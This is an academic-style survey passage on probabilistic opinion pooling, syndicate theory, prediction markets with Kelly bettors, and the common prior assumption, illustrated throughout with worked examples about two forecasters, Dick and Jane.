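Levi and the statistician Peter Walley questioned whether the group needs a single distribution. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana study a rule that returns the convex hull of the members' distributions. For Dick and Jane, the probabilities for E in this set range from .1 to .3, including every value in between. On Walley's interpretation, .1 is the most the group would pay for a ticket on E, and .3 is the least it would accept for one.

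Levi defends the hull by distinguishing the consensus people start an inquiry with from the one they reach by the end. At the start, they can set aside whatever is in dispute and keep what they share. Dick and Jane agree that E's probability is at least .1 and at most .3. They don't already agree on the average, .2, and they have found no evidence for it. Levi regards the average as a political settlement, like the outcome of a vote.

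The hull treats events separately, since the group's range for any event runs from the lowest member's probability to the highest. It is also externally Bayesian. The group updates the hull by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. After the test result, .1 becomes .31, .3 becomes .63, and .2 becomes .5, which is the average of .31 and .63 with Raiffa's weights. Every average in the hull changes its weights like this, but the hull contains all possible weights, so the set is the same whether the group pools or updates first. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the result to other ways of learning, including a form of Jeffrey conditioning, which handles evidence that makes an event more likely without making it certain.

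The hull preserves independence only in part. Its probabilities for an allergy range from .2 to .8 whether or not it is snowing, so learning the weather doesn't change the range. But the hull also contains the distribution halfway between Dick's and Jane's, under which the weather report is worth buying. Levi's E-admissibility rule permits any option that is best under some distribution in the set, so a group that follows it may buy the report.

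### Whether the averages belong in the set

The group could avoid this by keeping only the members' own distributions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that this smaller set meets every condition the hull meets and also preserves independence. Elkin and Pettigrew find that keeping this set is the only rule they examine that satisfies all the conditions on their list.

Levi thought that leaving out the averages would prejudge the inquiry. He wrote that weighted averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", and that people who suspend judgement should not exclude a possible resolution. Stewart and Ojea Quintana add that Dick and Jane have not agreed to reject .2. This argument is persuasive for a single event. But with the allergy and the snow, Dick and Jane agree on something that every average between their distributions contradicts, so it is hard to see how a set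 meant to represent their common ground can include those averages. Elkin and Wheeler allow the hull without requiring it.

Elkin and Pettigrew also consider an argument from accuracy. Suppose we score a probability by its squared distance from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't. Dick and Jane would both expect .3 to score better than .4, so .4 is a poor candidate for the group. But .2 avoids this objection, because any change that Dick would expect to improve it, Jane would expect to make it worse. The hull contains exactly the distributions that avoid the objection. This is a good reason to exclude every distribution outside the hull, but only a weak reason to include every distribution inside it.

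Whichever set a group chooses, it needs to store the distributions, not only the ranges of probabilities. Elkin and Wheeler imagine two forecasters who assign probabilities of .2 and .6 to heads on a biased coin, and .4 and .55 to rain. Both think the coin is irrelevant to the rain. Two more forecasters join with the same probabilities for heads and rain, but one thinks heads makes rain more likely and the other thinks it makes rain less likely. The ranges for heads, for rain, and for rain given heads can all stay the same, even though the group no longer agrees that the coin is irrelevant.

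### Indecision and extreme members

The smaller set doesn't reduce indecision over a single ticket. With either set, Dick and Jane have no shared ranking of buying and not buying at any price between .1 and .3. Evidence can even increase indecision temporarily. The test result increased the width of their range from .2 to .32.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend this caution with a story about a couple buying a used car. Lisa would pay 6,000 dollars and Stan 9,999. They compromise on 8,000, and then an appraiser values the car at 6,000 at most. If they had walked away and the appraiser had said 10,000, the story would support the opposite lesson.

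The economist Robert Nau objected that a range can only grow as more people join, whereas a larger pool of opinions should be able to give a more precise answer. One extreme member can account for most of the range. If 99 people give E probability .2 and one gives it .99, a linear pool with equal weights moves only to .208, but the hull stretches from .2 to .99. An expert who knows the rule could submit an extreme number on purpose, and the rule has no weights to discount it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that common ground naturally shrinks as a group grows, and that it is evidence that should narrow the range. If members don't trust someone's judgement, they can decline to seek consensus with that person. This reply is consistent, but it makes the choice of members crucial, and the rule doesn't guide that choice.

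The range can also miss the right answer when members have different evidence. Suppose Dick and Jane both started with a probability of .2 for E, and each moved to .3 on separate evidence that is independent given whether E is true. Their combined evidence supports a probability of .42, but any range or average of their opinions gives only .3. Franz Dietrich and Christian List recommend multiplicative pooling for such cases, which here means multiplying the members' odds and dividing by their shared prior odds. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that the hull does not do this, on the grounds that one member's private evidence is not yet common ground. Dick and Jane would do better to share their evidence before pooling their opinions.

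Yang describes a compromise between using one weighted average and keeping all of them. The group keeps a set of weights and judges each act by the weights that make it look worst. Yang derives this rule by allowing the group to be more cautious when it pools opinions after seeing the evidence than when it pools them beforehand, because the updated opinions no longer show how well each expert predicted that evidence. Dick and Jane might allow only weights between .4 and .6, which would narrow their range to .18 to .22, but they would still have to agree on those limits.

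## From 1968: betting and trading among members who disagree

Dick and Jane could also deal with their disagreement by betting, since he would gladly sell her a ticket on E at any price between 10 and 30 cents. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson studied "syndicates", groups that choose projects together and divide the payoff. He asked when such a group acts like one person with a single probability distribution.

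### Wilson's syndicates

Suppose a project pays the group *x* dollars in state *s*, and the members divide the money so that nobody could gain except at someone else's expense. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, start from the condition that such a division has to meet:

$$a_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i'(z_i(x,s))=\mu(x,s)\quad\text{for every member } i.$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the member's share, *u*ᵢ′ is how much that member values one more dollar, and *a*ᵢ is a fixed weight. If the left side were higher for Dick than for Jane in one state and lower in another, they could both gain by swapping dollars between the two states. The right side, μ, is how much the group values an extra dollar in state *s*. The group acts as a single Bayesian agent if μ splits into two factors, one that depends only on the state and one that depends only on the total payoff. The first factor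 is then the group's probability, and the second is its marginal utility.

Exponential utilities, *u*ᵢ(*c*) = −exp(−*c*/*t*ᵢ), meet this requirement. The number *t*ᵢ is the member's risk tolerance in dollars, and a higher number means a willingness to take larger gambles. Solving the condition for each member's share gives

$$z_i=t_i\ln p_i(s)-t_i\ln\mu+\text{constant}.$$

The shares add up to *x*. If *T* is the sum of the risk tolerances, it follows that

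$$\mu(x,s)=K\,e^{-x/T}\prod_i p_i(s)^{t_i/T}.$$

The product is the logarithmic pool, with each member weighted by their share of the group's risk tolerance. Trade thus leads to the same pool that was derived earlier from a condition about updating.

Suppose Dick's risk tolerance is 30 dollars and Jane's is 10. Their weights are then 3/4 and 1/4, and the group's probability for E is about .135. They reach the efficient division when Jane buys about ten 1-dollar tickets from Dick at 13.5 cents each. Afterwards, both would pay about 13.5 cents for a further small ticket. Dick now owes Jane about 10 dollars if E happens, so money in that event has become more valuable to him and less valuable to her.

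The trade makes Dick and Jane agree even on large projects. An exponential utility is proportional to its own derivative, so the condition above makes each member's expected utility from a joint project a fixed multiple of the same sum. Once they agree on their side bet and split all returns three to one, they rank every joint project the same way, so their unanimity ranking of these projects has no gaps.

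This is consistent with Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, because the group's probability now depends on its members' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs. The agreement covers only payoffs the members can divide, so it would not help Dick and Jane choose between a concert and a hike unless one could pay the other to give way.

### When a syndicate has no single probability

When members have logarithmic utilities, the group's probability is a linear pool, a weighted average of the members' probabilities. In an example from Amershi and Stoeckenius, two members with logarithmic utilities have different beliefs about a number between 0 and 1. Under one efficient division, the group acts on the simple average of their beliefs. If the second member's utility is instead the square root of money, μ no longer splits into two factors, and no single probability distribution and utility function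 describe the group.

*Who should we believe?* (Gollier, 2003) explains what goes wrong. If one member's probability is 1 per cent higher in one state than in another and everyone else's is the same in both, the group's probability is higher by 1 per cent times that member's share of the group's total risk tolerance. These shares usually change with wealth. Suppose one member has logarithmic utility, the other is twice as averse to proportional risks, and they divide the money evenly in some state. The first member's share is then two-thirds. In an otherwise identical state where the group has twice as much money, it is about 76 per cent, and where the group has half as much, about 55 per cent. The group's "probability" of a flood would therefore depend on how rich the group would be during the flood. The shares stay constant only if every member's risk tolerance rises with wealth at the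 same rate. That rate is zero for exponential utilities and one for logarithmic utilities.

Wilson thought that a group with differing beliefs acts as one agent only if its members' shares are linear in the total payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius found a counterexample, which we can illustrate by adding a third member, Tom, to Dick and Jane. Dick and Jane have logarithmic utilities and act together on a probability of .2. Tom has a square-root utility but already gives E probability .2, so he agrees with the pair, and the three act as one agent although their shares are not linear. If Jane left, Dick and Tom could not act as one agent. In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), Amershi and Stoeckenius correct Wilson's claim by proving that groups that can act as one agent whatever their members believe must share linearly. A group that acts on one prior today may therefore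 be unable to do so after someone joins, leaves or changes their mind.

### Two members bet their wealth

Dick and Jane now have 50 dollars each, and each bets so as to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule. If a ticket on E costs *q*, a member with a higher probability *p* stakes the fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of their wealth on E, and a member with a lower probability stakes (*q* − *p*)/*q* on not-E. The bets balance at a price of .20, where Jane stakes an eighth of her money and Dick stakes half of his.

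| | Stake | Wealth if E happens | Wealth if E does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 25.00 on not-E | 25.00 | 56.25 |
| Jane | 6.25 on E | 75.00 | 43.75 |

If E happens, their shares of the total become .25 and .75. If it doesn't, they become .5625 and .4375.

A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in two hypotheses, one giving E probability .1 and the other .3, would end up with these numbers. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove this in general in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the members' probabilities, *q* = Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. After E happens, member *i*'s share of the wealth is *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ/*q*, which is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of prior probability. If Dick and Jane bet on a second event of the same kind, the price is .25 if the first event happened and .1875 if it did not.

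Raiffa's formula shifts the weights of a linear pool in the same way, but a group has to agree to use it. Betting shifts them when the members settle up, without such an agreement. The group's prior under betting is the average of Dick's and Jane's distributions, weighted by how much money each brought. Anyone who thinks those weights are unfair would have to object to how the wealth is divided.

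The bettors' price also has a guarantee that does not depend on any probability being correct. A forecast's score in each round is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any number of rounds, the price's total score exceeds the best member's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that member's initial share of the wealth. For Dick and Jane this bound is ln 2, or about .69, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The proof uses only the fact that no member can end up with more than all the money.

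Exponential bettors behave differently over time. If Dick and Jane have equal risk tolerances and keep assigning probabilities of .1 and .3 to every event in a series, the price is .179 in each round, regardless of earlier outcomes, because the size of their bets does not depend on their wealth. Their group is a Bayesian agent whose single prior puts all its weight on a frequency of .179, so it never learns from the outcomes.

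Many gamblers stake only part of the amount given by the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of that amount is equivalent to following the full rule with the belief λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q*, where *p* is the gambler's own probability and *q* is the price. If Dick and Jane both halve their stakes, the price after E happens is .225 instead of .25. In a simulation of 100 bettors who staked a fifth of the full amount, recent outcomes influenced the price more than old ones, though a Bayesian who regarded the rounds as interchangeable would have weighted all outcomes equally.

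### Who keeps their money

Economists have long argued that markets price assets correctly because traders with bad forecasts lose their money to traders with good ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, remark that people often attribute this argument, wrongly, to Milton Friedman. They measure a trader's error by relative entropy. If an event happens with frequency ρ and a trader always gives it probability *p*, the error is

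$$I=\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{p}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the true frequency is .2, so the opening price in Dick and Jane's market is exactly right. Dick's error is .044 and Jane's is .026, so her wealth tends to grow relative to his by about 2 per cent a round. Chance outweighs this trend for hundreds of rounds, but in the long run Jane almost surely ends up with nearly all the wealth and the price approaches .3, so trading can make the price less accurate even as it removes the worse forecaster.

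*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that when a market selects the most accurate trader, it loses whatever accuracy came from opposite errors cancelling out. The paper also finds conditions under which the errors can keep cancelling out, in a model where some traders rely partly on the market consensus.

In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's prospects depend on saving as well as accuracy, through the quantity ln β − *I*, where the discount factor β measures patience. A trader with logarithmic utility consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period and invests the rest. If Dick's β is .98 and Jane's is .95, he scores −.065 and she scores −.077, so Dick eventually holds nearly all the wealth and the price goes to .1, even though his forecasts are worse.

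A trader vanishes, meaning their consumption shrinks to nothing, if anyone else has a higher score. If Dick and Jane are equally patient and the true frequency is about .186, their errors are equal, so their scores tie and neither ever wins for good. The price then keeps swinging between values close to .1 and values close to .3. With more than three states, a trader can tie for the highest score and still vanish if their beliefs lie between those of the survivors.

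How much accuracy matters depends on whether traders can choose how much to save and can bet on every state. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, recalls Blume and Easley's earlier result that when all traders save by the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth eventually own everything, but if nobody does, the winners need not be the best forecasters. Sandroni found that when traders choose how much to save and are equally patient, the market drives out those who predict inaccurately. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that attitudes to risk don't affect who survives when there is a market for every state. If some of these markets are missing, inaccurate traders can win. In one of their examples, an over-optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate.

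Traders who learn can correct a mistaken estimate. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with "no-regret" learners, which assume nothing about how outcomes arise and aim to do almost as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Regret is a trader's shortfall from that strategy, and a trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. A Bayesian whose prior covers finitely many hypotheses, including the true one, meets this condition and drives the no-regret learners out. But if its prior excludes the truth, even by a tiny margin, or if it makes small random errors in updating, the Bayesian almost surely vanishes.

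So markets favour Bayesians only if their priors include the truth, and a group whose members disagree can't check that beforehand. Frictions can also protect poor reasoners. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether poor reasoners last depends on how the two kinds of trader affect each other's returns and on how much the frictions they face differ.

### One price, one prior and agreement

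A single price doesn't show that a group has a single prior or that its members agree. After their 50-dollar bet, an extra dollar payable if E happens adds .1/25 = .004 to Dick's expected utility and .3/75 = .004 to Jane's. An extra dollar payable if E doesn't happen adds .016 for each of them. Both would therefore pay 20 cents for another small ticket that pays a dollar if E happens, and someone who saw only their small trades would wrongly conclude that both give E probability .2.

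In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau calls the number that such trades reveal a risk-neutral probability. It is a person's probability for a state multiplied by the relative value of money to them in that state. People who trade freely end up with equal risk-neutral probabilities, whatever they believe.

A group has a single prior only if one probability distribution also explains its choices when the stakes are larger or the total payoff changes. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) shows that this works when every trader has constant risk aversion. The traders' combined demand for a security is then that of a single "super-agent" whose belief equals the price. With a mixture of utility functions, every ticket still has a price, but the probability needed to explain the group's choices changes with its wealth.

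Neither condition involves anyone changing their mind. In another simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors followed the full Kelly rule, with beliefs scattered at random between 0 and 1. The price tracked the observed frequency closely over 150 rounds, although no bettor revised a belief and only the distribution of money changed. Dick still thinks E has probability .1 after losing half his wealth, and he will argue for .1 in any decision whose results he and Jane cannot divide.

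He might do better to take Jane's opinion into account. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest in which the plain average of the entries outperformed 99.7 per cent of the participants. If he and Jane disagreed only because of private information, her eagerness to buy would give him new information, and the no-trade theorems of the early 1980s imply that they would not bet at all. The calculations above assume that he ignores this information. They also assume that both accept the market price as given, which is more realistic in a large market than between two people who could haggle.

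### Are the gains from betting real?

Dick and Jane each expect to gain from their bet, but it creates no money. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two exchanges that have the same algebra. In the first, Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, and they swap fruit. In the second, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year. Ann gives this probability 2/3 and Bill gives it 1/3. The usual defence of the *ex post* approach applies here too, because Ann and Bill cannot both be right, whereas Alice and Bob's tastes cannot be mistaken.

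Gilboa and colleagues object to only some trades between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that will net 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose the initial million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at .9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor who is neutral about risk, thinks the chance is only .3 but will put up the million for half the profit. At that probability, his expected gain is 800,000 dollars. Both would still want the deal if they agreed that the chance was .3, or that it was .9.

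On their definition, one option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if everyone it affects prefers it and there is a single probability distribution under which they would all prefer it. Barry's investment meets both conditions. Dick and Jane's bet fails the second, because any probability that gave Jane an expected gain in money would give Dick an expected loss, and neither of them likes risk.

A regulator could apply the second part of the test without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared distribution exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected people's utilities, the weighted sum rises in at least one state. With equal weights on the logarithms of Dick's and Jane's wealth, the sum falls from 7.82 to 7.54 if E happens and to 7.81 if it doesn't, so their bet fails. The *ex post* judge makes the same calculation, but the test uses it only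 to reject bets.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, describe a bet between Joe Stiglitz and Wilson, the theorist of syndicates, about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe was 90 per cent sure that it did, and Wilson was 90 per cent sure that it didn't. They bet 100 dollars, and the winner was to pay 50 dollars to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to find out. Each expected to gain 35 dollars, yet together they were certain to lose 50. The paper's rule rejects an option if total expected welfare is lower under every weighted average of the members' beliefs, so it can be applied without deciding who is right. If Wilson had thought that the pillow was poisonous and that destroying it was a public service, the rule would have been inconclusive.

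Brunnermeier and colleagues' test uses only probabilities in the convex hull of the members' beliefs, while Gilboa and colleagues' test allows any distribution, reasoning that if each member may be wrong, they may all be. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, which requires everyone to gain according to each member's belief. Other economists have applied the same concern to policy. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, rank whole market structures when beliefs differ, including ones with borrowing limits or transaction costs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies which belief a planner should select when the members' own beliefs may be distorted.

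One reply is that a probability is only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices. On that view, Ann and Bill differ just as Alice and Bob do, and nobody has made a mistake. Gilboa and colleagues accept that their definition is useless to anyone who thinks so. They answer that people do treat beliefs and tastes differently, because people ask experts what the climate will do but not what to enjoy. Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid the issue by setting aside disagreements that come from different priors. They aim their rule at people who misread evidence, for instance through overconfidence, so their argument has less force against Dick and Jane, who have both reasoned correctly from their own priors.

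Another reply is that betting can have side benefits. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that speculation gives traders a reason to gather information, which can help other people insure themselves, and that it can revive markets where buyers fear being sold bad goods. Two friends may also enjoy a bet.

A group that forbids bets overrides a preference all its members share, and so violates the weak Pareto condition. It also gives up the trades that made a syndicate's ranking complete. No-betting dominance removes some of the members' shared rankings and adds none, so a group that relies on it has more gaps in its ranking. Dick and Jane can have one price and, with the right utilities, one prior, but only if they hold bets that each expects the other to lose.

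## From 1976: whether rational agents must share a prior

Betting doesn't change Dick's and Jane's opinions. Talking might bring their probabilities for E, .1 and .3, together if these differ only because each knows something the other doesn't. Under the common prior assumption, agents' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. If this holds for all rational agents, Dick and Jane could always reach a single probability by sharing what they know, and by Harsanyi's theorem they could then act as one Bayesian agent even if their tastes differed.

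The common prior assumption comes from game theory, where players need beliefs about each other's beliefs. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) calls a game consistent if every player's probabilities come from conditioning one basic distribution on what that player knows. It argues that analysts should treat games as consistent unless they have a special reason not to. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) reports the underlying principle that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann later used the assumption to derive how Bayesian players act, as Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016) explains. If they share a prior over everything relevant, including their own choices, they act as if a mediator had drawn a joint plan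 at random and told each player only their own part, and no player gains by departing from their part.

### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

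Aumann's example shows why two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, and A is the event that the state is 1 or 4. Dick can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Jane can tell only whether it is 4. The true state is 1, so Dick gives A probability 1/2 and Jane gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But as far as Jane knows, the state might be 3, and in that state Dick could not tell whether her probability was 1/3 or 1.

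Jane and Dick now take turns announcing their probabilities. Jane announces 1/3, which rules out state 4 for both of them. If the state were 3, Dick would now know it, and his probability would drop to 0. He repeats 1/2 instead, so Jane rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 too.

The proof is short. Let *M* be the smallest event that is common knowledge. It consists of whole blocks of states that Dick can't tell apart, and in every block his probability for A is the same number, *q*_D. Averaging over the blocks gives *q*_D as the probability of A given *M*. Jane's blocks also make up *M*, so

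$$q_D=\frac{p(A\cap M)}{p(M)}=q_J.$$

With different priors, the fraction would contain *p*_D for Dick and *p*_J for Jane, and nothing would make the two values equal.

Even when agents share a prior, they can agree on a probability that doesn't reflect all their combined evidence. Suppose Dick sees one fair coin land and Jane sees another. Each gives probability 1/2 to the coins matching, and telling each other these probabilities will never change them. If they instead told each other how their coins landed, they would know whether the coins match.

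Aumann conceded that the theorem might count as evidence against shared priors, since people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily". But he did not think this evidence conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

### Why private information doesn't lead to bets

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied the same reasoning to trade. In their example, two risk-neutral people, Dick and Jane, share a prior over an event E and a signal, but each sees the signal only roughly. In their bet, Dick pays Jane a dollar if E happens, and Jane pays Dick a dollar if it doesn't.

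| Signal | Probability with E | Probability with not-E | What Jane sees | What Dick sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | .05 | .15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | .05 | .05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | .15 | .05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | .05 | .20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If the signal is 3, Jane sees "3 or 4" and gives E probability 2/3. Dick sees "2 or 3" and gives not-E probability 2/3, so both want the bet. But each should consider when the other would accept. If the signal were 1, Dick would know it and refuse, because E would be very likely. So when Jane sees "1 or 2", his acceptance would mean that the signal is 2, where she would probably lose, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Dick should refuse when he sees "4 or 5". The bet can therefore take effect only when the signal is 3. E then has an even chance, so neither expects to gain, and they won't bet if they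 dislike risk even slightly.

The general theorem applies to people who have already traded until no further trade would benefit them all, and then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone would accept some new trade, nobody strictly gains from it. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

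Milgrom and Stokey's proof does not require a common prior. The traders can disagree about how likely E is, provided they agree on how likely each signal is if E is true and if it is false. Dick and Jane meet this condition after they have bet by the Kelly rule, even though their priors are .1 and .3. If they then see the test result that is four times as likely if E is true, the price at which both are content moves from 20 cents to 50, but neither wants to buy or sell a ticket. People with different priors may therefore bet once and then stop, so the absence of new trades does not show that they share a prior.

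### A test for a common prior

When a model has finitely many states, the members' beliefs are consistent with a common prior if and only if no bet gives every member an expected gain in every state. A bet here is any set of payments among the members that add up to zero.

Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, gives a geometric proof. Each piece of information that Dick might receive would leave him with some probability distribution. The priors that could have produced all these distributions are exactly their weighted averages, so they form a convex hull. Jane has a hull too, and a common prior is any point in both. If the hulls don't meet, a flat boundary separates them, and from this boundary we can read off payments *f* from Jane to Dick such that, in every state,

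$$E_D f > 0 > E_J f.$$

Before Dick and Jane receive any information, each hull is a single point, and the 1-dollar ticket on E that Jane buys for 20 cents is such a bet.

The test can detect a conflict even when Aumann's theorem has nothing to work on. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, discuss an example by the economist Faruk Gul. Suppose Jane knows whether it has rained. Dick doesn't, and his probability for rain is either .4 or .5. Whether or not it has rained, Jane thinks these two numbers equally likely. All this is common knowledge, but there is no uncertain event for which both members' probabilities are. Still, no common prior fits. Jane's beliefs imply that the odds of rain are the same whichever number Dick holds, while Dick's imply odds of 2 to 3 in one case and even odds in the other. A ticket with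 these payments exposes the conflict:

| | Dick's probability for rain is .4 | Dick's probability for rain is .5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 cents |
| No rain | 20 cents | 2 cents |

Jane always values the ticket at 11 cents and Dick at 12, so both expect to gain if she sells it to him for 11.5.

Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recounts the history of the test. Morris proved the result in a 1991 doctoral thesis but "foolishly" attached little importance to it. Nau and Kevin McCardle's 1990 work already contained it implicitly, and Yossi Feinberg found it independently in 1996. Morris points out that the test concerns only what members believe once they have their private information, so two people with different priors can still pass if they differ only about how likely each was to receive their own information.

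Morris also gives a version with an outside dealer, who buys the ticket on E from Dick at 12 cents and sells it to Jane at 28, making 16 cents whatever happens. Nobody could do this to a single Bayesian agent, but Dick and Jane can avoid it without adopting a single prior, by trading with each other first and keeping the 16 cents between them.

### What a prior stage could be

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asked why economists let each agent have its own utilities but not its own probabilities, when Savage had derived both from the same preferences. Hédoin reports that Morris found most defences of a common prior pragmatic. One is that a modeller who could choose everyone's priors freely could explain any behaviour, but a modeller can do much the same by choosing utilities. The assumption also fits badly with financial markets, where people routinely trade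 on differences of opinion.

Harsanyi defended shared priors more ambitiously, arguing that criteria such as simplicity determine which probabilities are rational. Hédoin replies that such criteria can't settle what to expect of other people. Ann's best forecast of Bob's choice depends on Bob's prior, so if she doubts that he follows the criteria, she has reason not to follow them herself.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul asked what the prior in these models represents. It may be what the players believed at some earlier time. If so, they may have believed different things, and they must also have assigned probabilities to their own future choices, which is odd for people who were going to make those choices. Or there may have been no earlier time, and the model only describes what each player now believes about the world and about the others' beliefs. Then every state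 except the actual one is a notational device, and it makes no sense to ask what anyone believed before learning which state was actual.

Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as in many axiomatic theories. If players with the same information would have the same probabilities, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, a common prior follows. Hédoin objects that the first condition restates the common prior assumption. Bonanno and Nehring have a better answer to Gul, which needs no earlier stage. On their account, two people's beliefs are consistent when no expectation of the kind in the rain example is both common knowledge and different for the two. This makes the assumption meaningful as a description of how people's present beliefs fit together, but it gives neither person a reason to think that their own beliefs are at fault when the two sets don't fit.

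Aumann had once tried to describe the earliest stage directly, in an argument that he made in a 1985 draft and then removed. Gilboa (1992) discusses it in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*. Aumann imagined taking away all of a person's information, including everything they have learned and even their genes. What remains is an "empty shell", which can reason but doesn't know which person it will become. He argued that since nothing distinguishes one shell from another, they should all have the same prior.

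Aumann himself found the flaw: two shells might both contain the sentence "I am more likely than the other shell to become player 1". Their contents are identical, but they disagree, because "I" refers to a different shell in each. We also cannot remove every sentence about who a shell is. Gilboa argues that if an angel whispers "You are David" into one shell's ear, the shell can use this information only if it already knows that the ear is its own.

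### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

The economist Robin Hanson took another route. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what an agent can reasonably believe about where its prior came from. To represent such beliefs, Hanson gives each agent a "pre-prior" *q*ᵢ, a probability distribution that covers both ordinary events and the priors that everyone might have received. The pre-rationality condition is

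$$q_i(E\mid p_1,\dots,p_n)=p_i(E).$$

An agent's prior must equal its pre-prior updated on which prior each agent received. Different agents can have different pre-priors.

Suppose Dick thinks that he and Jane could just as easily have received each other's priors. By the condition, his pre-prior gives E probability .1 under the actual assignment and .3 under the swapped one. Bayes' rule then implies that he had a 75 per cent chance of receiving the higher prior if E is true, but only about a 44 per cent chance if E is false. So Dick has to believe that his prior tends to be higher when E is true. Jane has to believe the same about her own prior, and that Dick's tends to be lower when E is true. If either of them thinks that a coin toss unrelated to E decided who received which prior, then E is equally likely under both assignments, and the condition can hold only if the priors are the same.

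Hanson's example is a gene for optimism. Under Mendel's rules, which of two siblings inherits the gene is random, and the one who does has no more reason to be optimistic. A pre-rational sibling who accepts these rules can't let the gene affect her prior. Similarly, two astronomers with the same data may disagree about whether the universe is infinite. To justify this pre-rationally, each would have to believe that whatever gave them their prior was sensitive to the size of the universe, and nothing in genetics supports that.

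One objection is that nobody ever had a pre-prior, and people learn about genetics long after they have formed opinions. Hanson accepts that pre-priors are counterfactual, and shows that the results still hold if we take such background knowledge as given. A more serious difficulty is that an agent needs some prior to judge whether the source of its prior was reliable. Since Hanson lets pre-priors differ, two agents can both be pre-rational and disagree forever, each convinced that its own origins were the better guide. The argument is persuasive only when people agree more about the origins of their beliefs than about the beliefs themselves. That seems likely for siblings considering their genes, but less likely for people who each trust the tradition they were raised in.

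### Priors that someone designed

A designed agent may have had a real prior stage, since somebody chose its starting assumptions and may have kept a record. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* imagines an AI whose drunk programmer set its "optimism" parameter. At −100 the AI would always expect disaster, and at +100 it would expect heaven. If the AI learns that the setting was a typing error, it can hardly believe that the error was correlated with the state of the world, so pre-rationality requires it to stop relying on that setting. But the record doesn't supply a replacement. To average over the settings it might have had, the AI needs a pre-prior, which also came from the programmer.

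Inspection helps less when the designers made a deliberate choice. Suppose one team builds a system that strongly favours simple explanations, and another builds one that favours them only weakly. Both systems can read both teams' notes and agree on how each was designed, but still disagree about whether the world is simple enough to justify the first team's choice.

The condition also doesn't tell an agent what to do if the agent fails to meet it. Wei Dai, in the discussion of *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, considers two AIs in symmetrical positions. Each could infer that if it moved towards the other's beliefs, the other would move towards its own, and both might be better off by their own priors. For example, suppose Dick and Jane each forecast E, care equally about the accuracy of both forecasts, and measure errors by squared distance. By Dick's probabilities, his own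 forecast of .1 is ideal and Jane's forecast of .3 adds .04 to the expected penalty. If both forecast .2, each forecast adds .01, for a total of .02. The totals are the same by Jane's probabilities. So both expect to gain by forecasting .2, though neither has found any reason to believe it.

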